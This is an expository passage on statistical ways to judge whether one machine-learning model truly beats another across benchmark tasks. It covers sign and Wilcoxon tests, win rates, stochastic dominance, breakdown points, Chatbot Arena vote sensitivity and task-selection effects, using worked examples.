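Some researchers count a win only if it is statistically significant on its own task, because the others might be luck. Demšar objects with a thought experiment in which one method beats another on all of a thousand data sets, but never significantly. Luck could explain any one of those wins but not all of them, yet counting only significant wins would ignore them all.

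The sign test ignores the size of each win. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Demšar recommends for comparing two models over several data sets, uses some of that information. It has four steps:

1. Rank the per-task differences by size, ignoring their signs, so that the smallest gets rank 1. Differences of equal size share the average of their ranks.
2. Add up the ranks of the tasks the first model won.
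3. Add up the ranks of the tasks the second model won. (Demšar splits the ranks of tied tasks between the two sums.)
4. Compare the smaller sum with a published critical value. The result is significant if the sum is no larger than that value.

A and B differ by one point on seven tasks, which share ranks 1 to 7, so each gets the average rank, 4. They differ by two points on two tasks, which share ranks 8 and 9, so each gets 8.5. They differ by 15 points on the last task, which gets rank 10.

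| Size of difference | Rank of each task | Tasks A won | Tasks B won | Ranks for A | Ranks for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 points | 8.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| 15 points | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **4** | **6** | **22** | **33** |

The rank sums slightly favor B, the model with the lower mean. The difference is not statistically significant, because the smaller sum is 22 and the critical value for ten tasks is 8. If A had won task 1 by 3 points instead of 15, the rank sums would be the same, but B would have the higher mean.

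Using ranks makes the test less sensitive than an average to one extraordinary result, and more sensitive than a plain count to a consistent pattern. In the C4.5 comparison, both losses were small (0.005 and 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the largest wins were 0.047 and 0.063. The rank sums are 93 and 12. The smaller sum is below 21, the critical value for 14 data sets, so the tuned version is significantly better. The two ties do not change the result here. Demšar advises against rounding scores before the test, because rounding creates ties and makes real differences harder to detect.

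Neither test can show much with only a few tasks. A model that wins all five tasks in a suite gets a probability of 0.0625 in both tests, which misses the 5% level. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) note in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning papers typically use as few as three to five data sets. For such small collections, they point to a rule by Rotem Dror and co-authors that accepts a new method only if it improves on every data set, with a correction for the number of tests. The rule works well with few data sets but becomes very strict with many, where Wilcoxon's test is the better choice.

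Both tests need the usual correction for multiple comparisons when an analyst compares many pairs of models. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) recommends such a correction but favors replacing both tests with Bayesian versions. Roughly, a Bayesian test gives the probability that one model is better, given the data and some prior assumptions, whereas a p-value gives the probability of data at least this uneven if neither model is better.

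### How many wins are enough

A bare majority is the lowest defensible threshold for "wins on most tasks". Oh requires a win rate above 0.6, so B's six wins out of ten against A would not be enough. Oh calls this threshold lenient because Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 0.75 for saying that one algorithm outperforms another. The table gives the fewest wins needed to meet each threshold and to make the sign test significant at the 5% level.

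| Tasks (*k*) | More than half | More than 0.6 | At least 0.75 | Significant in the sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 13 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 30 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| 57 | 29 | 35 | 43 | 37 |

With eight tasks, a bare majority is enough to meet Oh's threshold, and a model that is no better than its rival has a 36% chance of reaching it. That chance falls to about 6% with the 57 tasks in MMLU. A win rate of 0.65 on MMLU is therefore much stronger evidence that a model is better than the same rate on a speech recognition leaderboard with eight tasks.

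The 0.75 in Bouthillier and colleagues is the probability that method A beats method B on *one given task* when a researcher retrains both with a new data split, new random starting values and so on. They estimate it from repeated paired runs, whereas a win rate is the share of tasks on which a model wins.

To choose the threshold, they measured how much results fluctuate in five case studies, including image classification and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule, and then simulated pairs of methods with known differences. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of the real improvements. Comparing averages over 50 runs against a fixed margin missed about 90%, because the margin was large. The rule based on the probability of winning a run missed about 30%, with about 5% false positives. A threshold of 0.75 separated ordinary fluctuation from the size of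 improvement that papers usually report, and it needs only 29 paired runs. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.6 would need about 180.

Even on a single task, A can pass their test while winning fewer than 75% of the runs. The confidence interval for A's probability of winning must lie entirely above 50%, and its upper end must be above 75%. If A wins 20 of 29 runs (69%), the interval is about 52% to 86%, so A passes.

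A model's win rate across tasks can differ greatly from its probability of winning a single run. Suppose A has a slight advantage on every task and wins 60% of single runs on each. If the leaderboard reports one run per task, A's expected win rate is 60%. If it reports the average of 50 paired runs, most of the noise disappears and A should win about 96% of the tasks (assuming normally distributed noise). A's probability of winning a single run is 0.6 in both cases, below the 0.75 threshold, but its win rate across tasks easily passes the threshold when the runs are averaged. Averaging more runs doesn't always raise the win rate, though. If A won every run on four tasks and lost every run on the other six, its win rate would be 0.4 however many runs were averaged.

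Bouthillier and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't apply to finished models that users can reach only through a company's interface, since users can't retrain them. Many models on today's language leaderboards are of this kind. The 0.75 threshold therefore doesn't support using 0.75 as a win rate across tasks or show that 0.6 is lenient. Both are conventions when applied to tasks. A threshold of 0.6 is reasonable for a suite with dozens of tasks, but the sign test is more informative for a suite with eight.

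### Stricter ideas of "better"

The strictest standard is Pareto dominance, which requires the leader to do at least as well as its rival on every task and better on at least one. A dominates C, so no reweighting of the tasks could put C ahead. But if the leader loses even one task narrowly, this standard leaves the two models unranked, and such a loss is more likely in a longer suite. A model with an independent 95% chance of winning each of 57 subjects would win all of them only about one time in twenty.

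Stochastic dominance compares the two models' scores as distributions, without matching them task by task. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses two forms. First-order dominance requires the leader's score to be at least as high as the rival's at every percentile. With ten tasks, this means sorting each model's scores and comparing lowest with lowest, second lowest with second lowest, and so on. Second-order dominance requires only that the average of the leader's *j* lowest scores be at least as high as the average of the rival's *j* lowest, for every *j* from one to ten.

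| Position from the bottom | A's score | B's score | A's average so far | B's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 60 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 60 | 61.5 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 66 | 65 | 63.0 | 61.7 |
| 4 | 67 | 65 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 68 | 69 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| 6 | 71 | 70 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| 7 | 72 | 70 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| 8 | 75 | 73 | 67.8 | 66.5 |
| 9 | 77 | 78 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| 10 | 81 | 80 | 70.0 | 69.0 |

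A scores higher at seven positions and B at three, so neither has first-order dominance. A would have second-order dominance if its worst score were one point higher. As it is, someone who cares only about the worst result would choose B, while someone who cares about the average would choose A.

If one model has first-order dominance over another, anyone who prefers higher scores should prefer it, however much they value each extra point. If it has second-order dominance, anyone who prefers higher scores and also dislikes risk should prefer it. Disliking risk here means valuing an extra point more when the score is low. Second-order dominance is easier to achieve, and it implies that the model's mean score is at least as high as the other's. Neither definition ranks two models when people with reasonable but different preferences would disagree about which is better.

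Because exact dominance is so fragile, Nitsure and colleagues also use "almost" dominance. For the first-order version, they square the gap at each position in the two sorted lists and calculate the share of the total that comes from positions where the supposed leader is behind. The share is 0 if the leader fully dominates and 1 if the other model does. For A over B it is 3/34, or about 0.09, and the second-order figure is about 0.001. By this measure A is very close to dominating B, even though B beats it on six tasks out of ten.

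This is possible because sorting discards which score belongs to which task. Suppose model X scores 60, 70 and 80 on three tasks and model Y scores 70, 80 and 59. Y's sorted scores are 59, 70 and 80, so X has first-order dominance, but Y wins two of the three tasks. Pareto dominance implies first-order dominance, which implies second-order dominance, but neither kind of stochastic dominance implies that the leader wins even half the tasks. Both kinds are suitable for someone who doesn't know which task will come up, but not as evidence that the leader wins on most tasks.

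Comparing models is harder when a benchmark has several measures, such as accuracy and safety. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends first-order dominance to several measures and accounts for how they vary together. One model might be accurate and safe in the same answers, while another is accurate mainly when it is unsafe. If each measure has the same distribution for both models, comparing one measure at a time would show a tie, but the joint comparison leaves the models unranked because accuracy and safety are related differently in each.

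*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) uses generalized stochastic dominance, which also handles several measures. This method can rank more pairs than first-order dominance because it uses the sizes of differences where they are meaningful. One model dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function in which better scores have higher utility and larger improvements add more utility than smaller ones. Suppose X scores 60 and 80 on two tasks and Y scores 65 and 70. X has neither first-order nor second-order dominance over Y because its lowest score is lower. But when each model's scores are sorted, X is 5 points behind on the lower score and 10 points ahead on the higher one. If a 10-point improvement always adds more utility than a 5-point one, every permitted utility function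 favours X.

With a single score on a scale where any two differences can be compared, these conditions leave essentially one utility function, and the method amounts to comparing means. It is more useful with several measures. If X has the higher average accuracy and Y the higher average safety score, X comes out ahead under some permitted utility functions and Y under others, so the method leaves them unranked. Jansen and colleagues intend this, because they think a ranking should stay incomplete when the evidence is unclear. In their method, δ (not the per-task difference) sets the smallest difference in utility that counts. Raising it excludes some utility functions, so more pairs become comparable, but this requires a stronger assumption.

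### Curves and probabilities from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, often in video games. Researchers usually train each method several times on each game, so they have several scores per task. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend showing all of these scores in a performance profile. For each possible score τ, this curve gives the share of runs, over all *k* tasks and *N* runs per task, that did better:

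$$\hat{F}(\tau)=\frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{i,n}>\tau]$$

Here *x* with the subscripts *i* and *n* is the score of run *n* on task *i*. With one run per task, model A scores above 66 on 70% of the tasks and B on 60%. A scores above 77.5 on 10% of the tasks and B on 20%, so the curves cross. If one curve is never below the other and is higher somewhere, that method has first-order dominance. Agarwal and colleagues report that this rarely happens on suites with many tasks. For example, on 55 Atari games, the method IQN seemed better than the method Rainbow at scores above twice the human level and worse below it. The profile shows why a reader who wants superhuman play and one who wants to avoid poor play could disagree about which method is better.

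Their other tool, the probability of improvement, brings together the two kinds of repetition that the 0.75 threshold and the win rate keep apart. It is the chance that method X beats method Y on a randomly chosen task, with a new run of each:

$$P(X>Y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(X_i>Y_i)$$

If there is only one score per task, the probability of improvement is the win rate, apart from ties. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it on Procgen, a suite of 16 games, using ten runs per game. They compared pairs of methods in which the newer one had been claimed as an improvement. In several pairs, the newer method had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older one. UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating PLR, the method it had supposedly improved on.

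A probability of 0.6 can come from a slight advantage on every task, or from always winning on six tasks out of ten and always losing on the other four. Someone choosing a method for one particular task needs to know which. The probability of improvement also ignores the size of the wins, so it is the same for a method that improves every score by 1% as for one that doubles every score.

### Many small wins and one large loss

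The main objection to win rates is that many trivial wins can outweigh one important loss. Suppose a model beats its rival by one point on nine tasks and loses the tenth by thirty. Its win rate is 0.9, and the sign test is significant in its favour (p = 0.02). But its mean score is 2.1 points lower, and if failure on the tenth task does serious harm, few people would choose this model. Wilcoxon's test gives rank sums of 45 and 10, which is not a significant difference. But it would give the same result if the model had lost the tenth task by only two points.

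Nitsure and colleagues found something similar with real models. They combined eight automatic quality measures into one score for each of 5,000 answers per model. When they ranked the models by average win rate against the others, Flan-T5, an open model from Google, came sixth. It was close to last in every other ranking they tried, including those based on first-order dominance and on scores from ChatGPT. They conclude that choosing a language model by win rate is risky because win rates don't reflect how badly a model fails. They compared models on single answers, but the same arithmetic applies to whole tasks.

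The objection is decisive against using the win rate alone, but much weaker against reading it beside the mean, as Oh recommends. Readers need both because the mean reflects the thirty-point loss that the win rate hides, while the win rate shows that A's lead depends on task 1. A model with the higher mean and a high win rate has a broad advantage. If the two measures disagree, there is probably a task with an unusually large difference, which the reader can find in the per-task scores and weigh by how much that task matters. Here, A is by far the better choice for a buyer who needs task 1 done, and B is slightly better for a buyer who will never use it.

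Even with both numbers, a reader can miss an important loss if it is small in points. Both weight every task equally, but some tasks may matter more to a particular user. In Oh's example, someone picks a model for chemistry tutoring by its MMLU average and then finds that it is weak in chemistry. That model could also have won most of the 57 subjects. That person would have learned more from the chemistry scores alone.

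## Whether the lead survives the removal of a few tasks

If the makers of the invented ten-task suite had left out task 1, model B would have come first instead of model A. The breakdown point measures how easily a lead can disappear in this way. It is the smallest share of tasks whose removal takes away the leader's lead in mean score:

$$BP(A,B)=\frac{1}{k}\min\Big\{|S| : \sum_{i\notin S}\delta_i\le 0\Big\}$$

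*S* is a set of removed tasks, |*S*| is the number of tasks in it, and the sum covers the per-task differences that remain. A tie counts as the loss of the lead. To find the breakdown point:

1. Sort the tasks by the leader's advantage, largest first.
2. Remove the task at the top of the list and add up the remaining differences.
3. Keep removing the next task until the sum is zero or negative.
4. Divide the number of removed tasks by *k*.

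A scores 10 points more than B in total across the ten tasks. A leads by 15 points on task 1, so removing that task puts A 5 points behind over the other nine, with an average of 69.4 to B's 70. The breakdown point is 0.1 because removing one task out of ten is enough to reverse the lead. A outscores C on every task, so it stays ahead on any selection of them. That lead disappears only when no tasks are left, which gives a breakdown point of 1.

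The method is greedy, meaning that each time it removes the task that adds most to A's lead, without looking ahead. Oh points out that this is exact for a mean, although greedy methods often miss the best combination of steps. Whether A leads depends only on the sum of the remaining differences. For any number of removals, that sum is smallest when the largest differences are removed, so if removing the top five doesn't end the lead, removing any other five won't either. Sorting the differences once therefore avoids having to try all of the about 4.2 million ways to remove five of MMLU's 57 subjects.

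Removing a single task can erase the lead only if the leader's advantage on that task is at least *k* times its average lead, where *k* is the number of tasks. A leads B by an average of one point over ten tasks, so the task removed must be one on which A is ahead by at least ten points. A is ahead by fifteen on task 1, so removing that task puts B in the lead. If the leader has several rivals, the security of its first place depends on its lowest breakdown point against any of them.

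### Where the threshold of 0.2 comes from

Oh counts a lead as fragile if its breakdown point is 0.2 or less. By this standard, A's lead over B is fragile, but its lead over C is not. A lead is not fragile if it survives the removal of any one task from a suite of eight, or any eleven from a suite of 57.

Oh calls 0.2 "the standard threshold below which estimators are considered fragile" in robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate bad data, and cites Frank Hampel and a textbook by Peter Rousseeuw and Annick Leroy. There doesn't seem to be an established convention like this. The breakdown point in robust statistics is also a different quantity. It is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace with arbitrary values to push an estimate as far off as they liked, and it describes a method, such as the mean or the median, not a comparison between two models.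 The median tolerates bad values in almost half the data, but a single bad value can push a mean arbitrarily far off, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/*n* for *n* values. If the threshold for methods were 0.2, every mean over more than five tasks would count as fragile, whatever the models had scored.

No removal of tasks can put C ahead of A, but a mistyped score can. If someone entered A's 75 on task 1 as 57, A's mean would fall to 68.2 and C would lead by 0.8 points.

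Another related measure, the fragility index of clinical trials, is the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a significant result to become nonsignificant. Suppose 1 of 100 treated patients and 9 of 100 untreated patients have a heart attack. The difference is significant (p = 0.02 in Fisher's exact test). With one more heart attack in the treated group, p rises to 0.06, so the index is 1. The index counts outcomes changed rather than removed, and it is based on a loss of significance rather than a change in order. A's lead over B has no fragility index in this sense, because it isn't significant to begin with.

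For leads in mean score, then, 0.2 is a choice and not an inherited standard. Oh doesn't claim that it is uniquely correct.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Analysts can also remove single data points instead of whole tasks. Worst-case data dropping is the search for the smallest set of data points whose removal would change a conclusion. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, applied it to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a score θ so that

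$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Choosing which votes to remove is harder than choosing which tasks to drop from a mean. The scores depend on one another through shared opponents, so a single vote can shift the scores of models it didn't compare. Trying every combination is also impractical, since there are about 1.65 billion ways to remove two of the 57,477 votes. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, remove the votes that contribute most, and recalculate the ranking. The estimate can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the ranking, but the recalculation confirms every change they report.

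Removing two votes was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. The table gives the number of human votes or match results whose removal swapped first and second place on several platforms and, for comparison, in two sports.

| Source | Removed | Total | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
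| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, which was in second place, had surprisingly lost to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview. The two leaders were almost tied, as might be expected of versions of GPT-4 released less than three months apart. The result shows that first place between them was arbitrary, but it doesn't show that removing two votes could lift a mediocre model to the top.

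Confidence intervals don't remove the problem entirely. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking based on intervals, in which models can share a place. On some platforms, one model held first place alone in this kind of ranking until Huang and colleagues removed a small share of the votes.

MT-bench was far more robust, and Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also has only six models. Huang and colleagues found that rankings are more sensitive when models' scores are closer, and fewer models usually means wider gaps. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), six models kept the same order whether a crowd or experts judged the answers. But given the measured disagreement between the two groups, there was a 28% chance that at least one of six evenly spaced models would change place. The chance was 86% with ten models in the same range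 of scores, and almost 100% with twenty. A short leaderboard can therefore look stable only because no two of its models have scores close enough for them to swap places.

### Leaving out one task at a time

Other researchers have checked their rankings by removing each task in turn, putting it back before they remove the next. These leave-one-task-out checks never remove more than one task at once, but they usually compare the order of all the models and not just the top two. The comparison is usually a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. For *M* models, where *D* is the number of places each one moves,

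$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum D^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) ranked nine collections of training text by training the same small language model on each and averaging its scores over 11 tasks. They then removed each task in turn and ranked the collections again. The correlation between the new rankings and the full ranking was between 0.90 and 1.00, and six of the 11 removals left the ranking unchanged. The top two collections, Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM, kept their places every time.

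Nemotron-CC-HQ led DCLM by about 5 points on average, so removing one task could have erased its lead only if it was ahead by roughly 55 points on that task. The gaps were smaller further down the ranking. MixtureVitae was fourth with an average of 0.56, and the Pile was seventh with 0.54. When Nezhurina and colleagues left out CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, MixtureVitae fell to seventh place and the three collections below it each moved up one. MixtureVitae had scored 0.49 on that task, while FineWeb-Edu, with nearly the same overall average, had scored 0.21. The changes in rank give a correlation of 0.90, the lowest of the eleven.

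Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, ranked 30 language models on six datasets and found similarly high correlations when they removed one dataset at a time. The correlations averaged 0.984, and the lowest was 0.960, after removing HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 10,042 questions. However, their ranking pools all the questions and gives more credit for difficult ones, rather than averaging the dataset scores, so a small dataset has little influence on it. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, supplied only 646 of the 35,550 questions, and removing it gave a correlation of 0.997. If every task had the same weight, GPQA would have counted as much as HellaSwag.

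Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a similar check in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark of misalignment. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 narrow datasets, such as wrong medical advice, and measured how much each model's behaviour worsened on unrelated prompts, so a higher average is worse. They used leave-one-dataset-out correlations to confirm that the ranking didn't depend on one unusual dataset.

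The published averages also show which parts of the ranking are secure. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average, 0.565, followed by Llama-3.3-70B with 0.306. Over 13 datasets, the differences between their scores add up to about 3.4. Since scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, a single dataset can hardly contribute more than 1 to that total, so at least four would have to be removed before Llama caught up. The breakdown point is therefore about 0.31 (4/13) or higher. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B averaged 0.220 and 0.217, so their differences add up to about 0.04, which one dataset could easily account for.

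### Why a stable order can have an unstable winner

A high correlation over a whole ranking is weak evidence about first place, because the leader is only one of many models in the formula. If only the top two models swap places, the correlation is 0.983 with nine models and 0.9996 with 30. Among 30 models, the leader could fall to 13th place and the correlation would still be at least 0.960, the lowest that Zhang and colleagues found, if the other 29 kept their order. That probably didn't happen, but the correlation alone isn't enough to rule it out.

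*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) measured how stable first place and the whole ranking are when up to 5% of the data can be changed. On a set of Chatbot Arena votes, the robustness score was 0.993 for the whole ranking and 0.001 for first place. Even MT-bench, the most stable platform in the table above, scored only 0.048 for first place, compared with 0.985 for the whole ranking.

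*AI Cartography* (2026) found the same pattern after adjusting a large leaderboard for noise, without removing any tasks. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the original, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

So the stable orders and the two votes on Chatbot Arena are compatible. Most pairs of models in a long ranking are far apart, and these pairs dominate the correlation. A state-of-the-art claim is usually about two or three close models at the top. A leave-one-task-out check should therefore also report how many of the single-task removals left the leader in first place.

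### How the three tests are linked

Oh says effect size, win rate and breakdown point test "independent" properties, meaning that a pair of models can pass some of the tests and fail others. That is true at Oh's thresholds, but the three measures constrain one another.

The breakdown point can't be higher than the win rate. If we remove every task the leader won, only ties and losses remain, and the lead is gone. A beats B on four of the ten tasks, so removing those four is certain to erase its lead, although removing just one of them is enough.

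There is a lower limit too, and it depends on the effect size *d*. Suppose that removing *m* tasks ends the lead. The differences on those tasks must add up to at least the total over all the tasks, which is *k* times the mean difference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of *m* numbers is at most √*m* times the square root of the sum of their squares. The squares of all *k* differences add up to *k*(σ² + δ̄²), where δ̄ is the mean difference and σ is the standard deviation that divides by *k*. Therefore

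$$k\bar\delta\le\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{k(\sigma^2+\bar\delta^2)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{m}{k}\ge\frac{\bar\delta^2}{\sigma^2+\bar\delta^2}=\frac{d^2}{1+d^2}$$

Putting the two limits together gives

$$\frac{d^2}{1+d^2}\le BP\le WR$$

For A and B, the three values are 0.04, 0.1 and 0.4. For A and C, *d* is 3.16 with this standard deviation, and the lower limit on the win rate is 0.91. Nine wins in ten tasks would give a win rate of only 0.9, so *d* can be that large only if A wins all ten.

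The lower limit on the breakdown point reaches 0.2 when *d* is 0.5, so a lead with a larger effect size always passes the breakdown test. This also holds for the slightly smaller version of *d* that divides by *k* − 1. Oh writes that a pair "may exhibit large effects but poor stability". This can't happen if "large" has Cohen's meaning of 0.8 or more, because the breakdown point would be at least 0.39.

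In practice the link is often closer than these limits require. If there are many tasks and the per-task differences follow a bell curve, the effect size determines both of the other measures:

| Effect size (*d*) | Lowest possible breakdown point | Breakdown point with a bell curve | Win rate with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
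| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

On such a suite, a lead passes the effect-size test when *d* is above 0.2, the win-rate test when *d* is above about 0.25, and the breakdown test when *d* is above 0.35. The three would then be one test at three levels of strictness, with the breakdown test the strictest. They give separate information only when the differences don't follow a bell curve, for instance because of one very large win.

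On MMLU, the same pairs of models often failed more than one test. Among 190 pairs of top models, 23% failed on effect size, 34% on win rate and 35% on breakdown point. Oh found that 39% of the pairs failed at least one test, compared with the roughly 67% expected if the failures had been statistically independent. Pairs that failed any test failed 2.3 on average, so three failures for the same pair are not three separate pieces of evidence against the leader.

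### Is worst-case removal unfair?

Someone defending A could object that the breakdown point is biased against the leader, because it removes the leader's best results and leaves the rival's alone. If we removed one of the ten tasks at random, B would overtake A only one time in ten. In a long suite, a random removal is even less likely to be the most damaging one. There are about 36 million ways to remove six of 57 subjects, and perhaps only a few of them would end a given lead.

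One answer is that worst-case removal doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. Huang and colleagues, who make this point about votes, drop data only in the analysis and regard high sensitivity as a sign that the data contain little signal compared with noise. The search also identifies the data responsible, so people can inspect them. For A and B, it identifies task 1, where a reader can check whether the 15-point difference comes from a real strength or a faulty answer key.

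Tasks also drop out of suites for ordinary reasons, such as missing scores. Oh had to leave out 2 of 31 tasks on one leaderboard and 12 of 84 on another because of them. The 12 tasks came from three forecasting datasets with four horizons each. A model that is good at one horizon is probably good at the others, so losing such a group could damage a lead much more than losing the same number of tasks at random. Researchers can also choose which tasks to report.

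We can check the complaint that the test is one-sided by removing A's best result against B and also one of its two worst. The remaining differences add up to −3 points over eight tasks, so B is still ahead.

The objection is stronger against a fixed threshold of 0.2 in a long suite, because a suite of 57 subjects would rarely lose exactly the leader's eleven best, whereas losing one task out of eight is common. For a suite that long, it would help to publish the results of random removals alongside the breakdown point. A lead that survives nearly all random removals of eleven subjects, but not the worst one, is much safer than a lead that survives only half of them, even though both fail the test.

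Oh acknowledges that a low breakdown point may also reflect a varied suite rather than a weak leader. If nine tasks are so easy that all good models score about the same on them, the tenth will decide the ranking. That task may be the only useful one, in which case removing it would discard the best evidence in the suite.

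## Whether other tasks would give the same winner

Removing tasks from a suite can only show how much a lead depends on the tasks already in it. The claim that A is better across tasks in general also covers tasks that nobody has scored. To draw conclusions about those tasks, an analyst can treat the suite as a sample from a larger population of tasks, as a pollster treats a thousand voters as a sample of the electorate. A's lead in the suite is then an estimate of its average lead across that population, and another suite from the same population would give a somewhat different estimate.

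### The suite as a sample

Resampling gives a rough idea of how different that estimate could be. Suppose we draw ten tasks at random from the invented ten-task suite, allowing repeats, and compare the averages again. Each draw has a 90% chance of missing task 1, so the chance that all ten miss it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. B usually leads when task 1 is missing, but A almost always leads when it is included. B comes first in about 32% of the resampled suites, and C never beats A.

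But resampling only reuses the ten tasks we have, and we don't know how common tasks like task 1 are in the wider population. If the rest of the population resembles tasks 2 to 10, A has the higher average when more than about 3.6% of tasks resemble task 1. Finding one such task in ten is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%, so we can't tell from this suite which model is better on average.

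These calculations also assume that the suite is a random sample, but few suites are. *STRABLE* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 data tables that contain both text and numbers. It explicitly models the tables as independent draws from an unknown distribution, although its authors selected them by hand from 33 sources.

In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) describe a collection of datasets for classifying time series, which are measurements ordered by time. They acknowledge that it leans towards the lead archivist's interests, including insects, arrowheads and stars, and towards data that were easy to get. The archivists could turn images into many new datasets with a cheap scanner or camera, but they had no access to a brain scanner. An interval calculated from this archive describes what would happen if someone built another archive with the same interests and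 equipment.

### What the choice of tasks can do

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) is named for the many factors besides real superiority that can make a method look best, including the choice of tasks. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues took the scores of more than 55 language models, many of them variants of the same basic design, on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks. Then they recalculated the averages for every combination of tasks. Across the 70 ways to pick four of the eight tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were nearly 60 different orders of the top three or top five.

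Six models each won at least one of the 70 combinations of tasks, so the choice of tasks can change which model comes first. The number of winners doesn't show how often that happens, because one model could have won 65 combinations and the other five one each. Variants of one design are also likely to have close scores, so a different choice of tasks can easily change their order.

Researchers who choose their own datasets can benefit from this, even without meaning to. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets by their count (their table lists 14). For each method, they looked for the selection of datasets that made it look best.

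| Datasets chosen | Methods that could come first | Methods that could reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not given | 77% |

With four datasets, a favourable choice could put six of the 13 methods (46%) first. One of them was TCN, whose rank on single datasets ranged from first to last. It could still come first with a favourable choice of six datasets. Papers on forecasting methods typically use three to six datasets, though Roque and colleagues don't show that anyone chose them to make a method look better.

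Dau and colleagues made a useless method look good in a mock report on 20 datasets. The standard method gives a time series the label of the most similar labelled series, comparing the two point by point. Their "novel" method, FQT, first deletes the first quarter of every series, then does the same. FQT had a lower error rate than the standard method on all 20 datasets, by up to 6.8 percentage points. By a sign test, if the two methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, the probability of either one winning all 20 would be about two in a million.

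FQT cut the error rate by at least one point on only 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive. On a dataset of medical images, its error rate was 23 points higher than the standard method's. The mock report uses those 19 datasets and one more, on which FQT cut the error rate by 0.8 points. The effect size, win rate and breakdown point would all look excellent on those 20 datasets, because none of these measures accounts for how the tasks were chosen.

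Dau and colleagues accept a subset of datasets if the researchers explain the choice, and cite a study that used 17 datasets with few cases because its algorithm was slow. A reader can trust such a choice more if the researchers made it before they had any results.

### Comparing one half of a suite with the other

A suite's owner can check how much the choice of tasks matters by splitting the suite in two and ranking the models on each half. There are 126 ways to split the invented suite into two halves of five tasks. A always beats B in the half that contains task 1, but B beats A in the other half in 112 of the splits, so the two halves give different winners 89% of the time.

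Burzer, King and colleagues (2026), in *HARENA*, did this with a real suite of 29 datasets, using models that recognise activities such as walking from the motion sensors in phones, watches and other wearable devices. They drew two non-overlapping sets of datasets, ranked 17 models by mean score on each, and repeated this 2,000 times for each set size. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means half the pairs have swapped.

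| Datasets in each set | Median τ | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 39.5% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 18.5% |
| 14 | 0.68 | 16% |

Even with 14 datasets on each side, about one pair of models in six changes order. Many of those pairs probably have close scores, since eight models average within 2.5 points of the leader. The leader, CNN-HAR, averages 74.4% and the runner-up 74.0%, but the runner-up scores higher on 15 of the 29 datasets.

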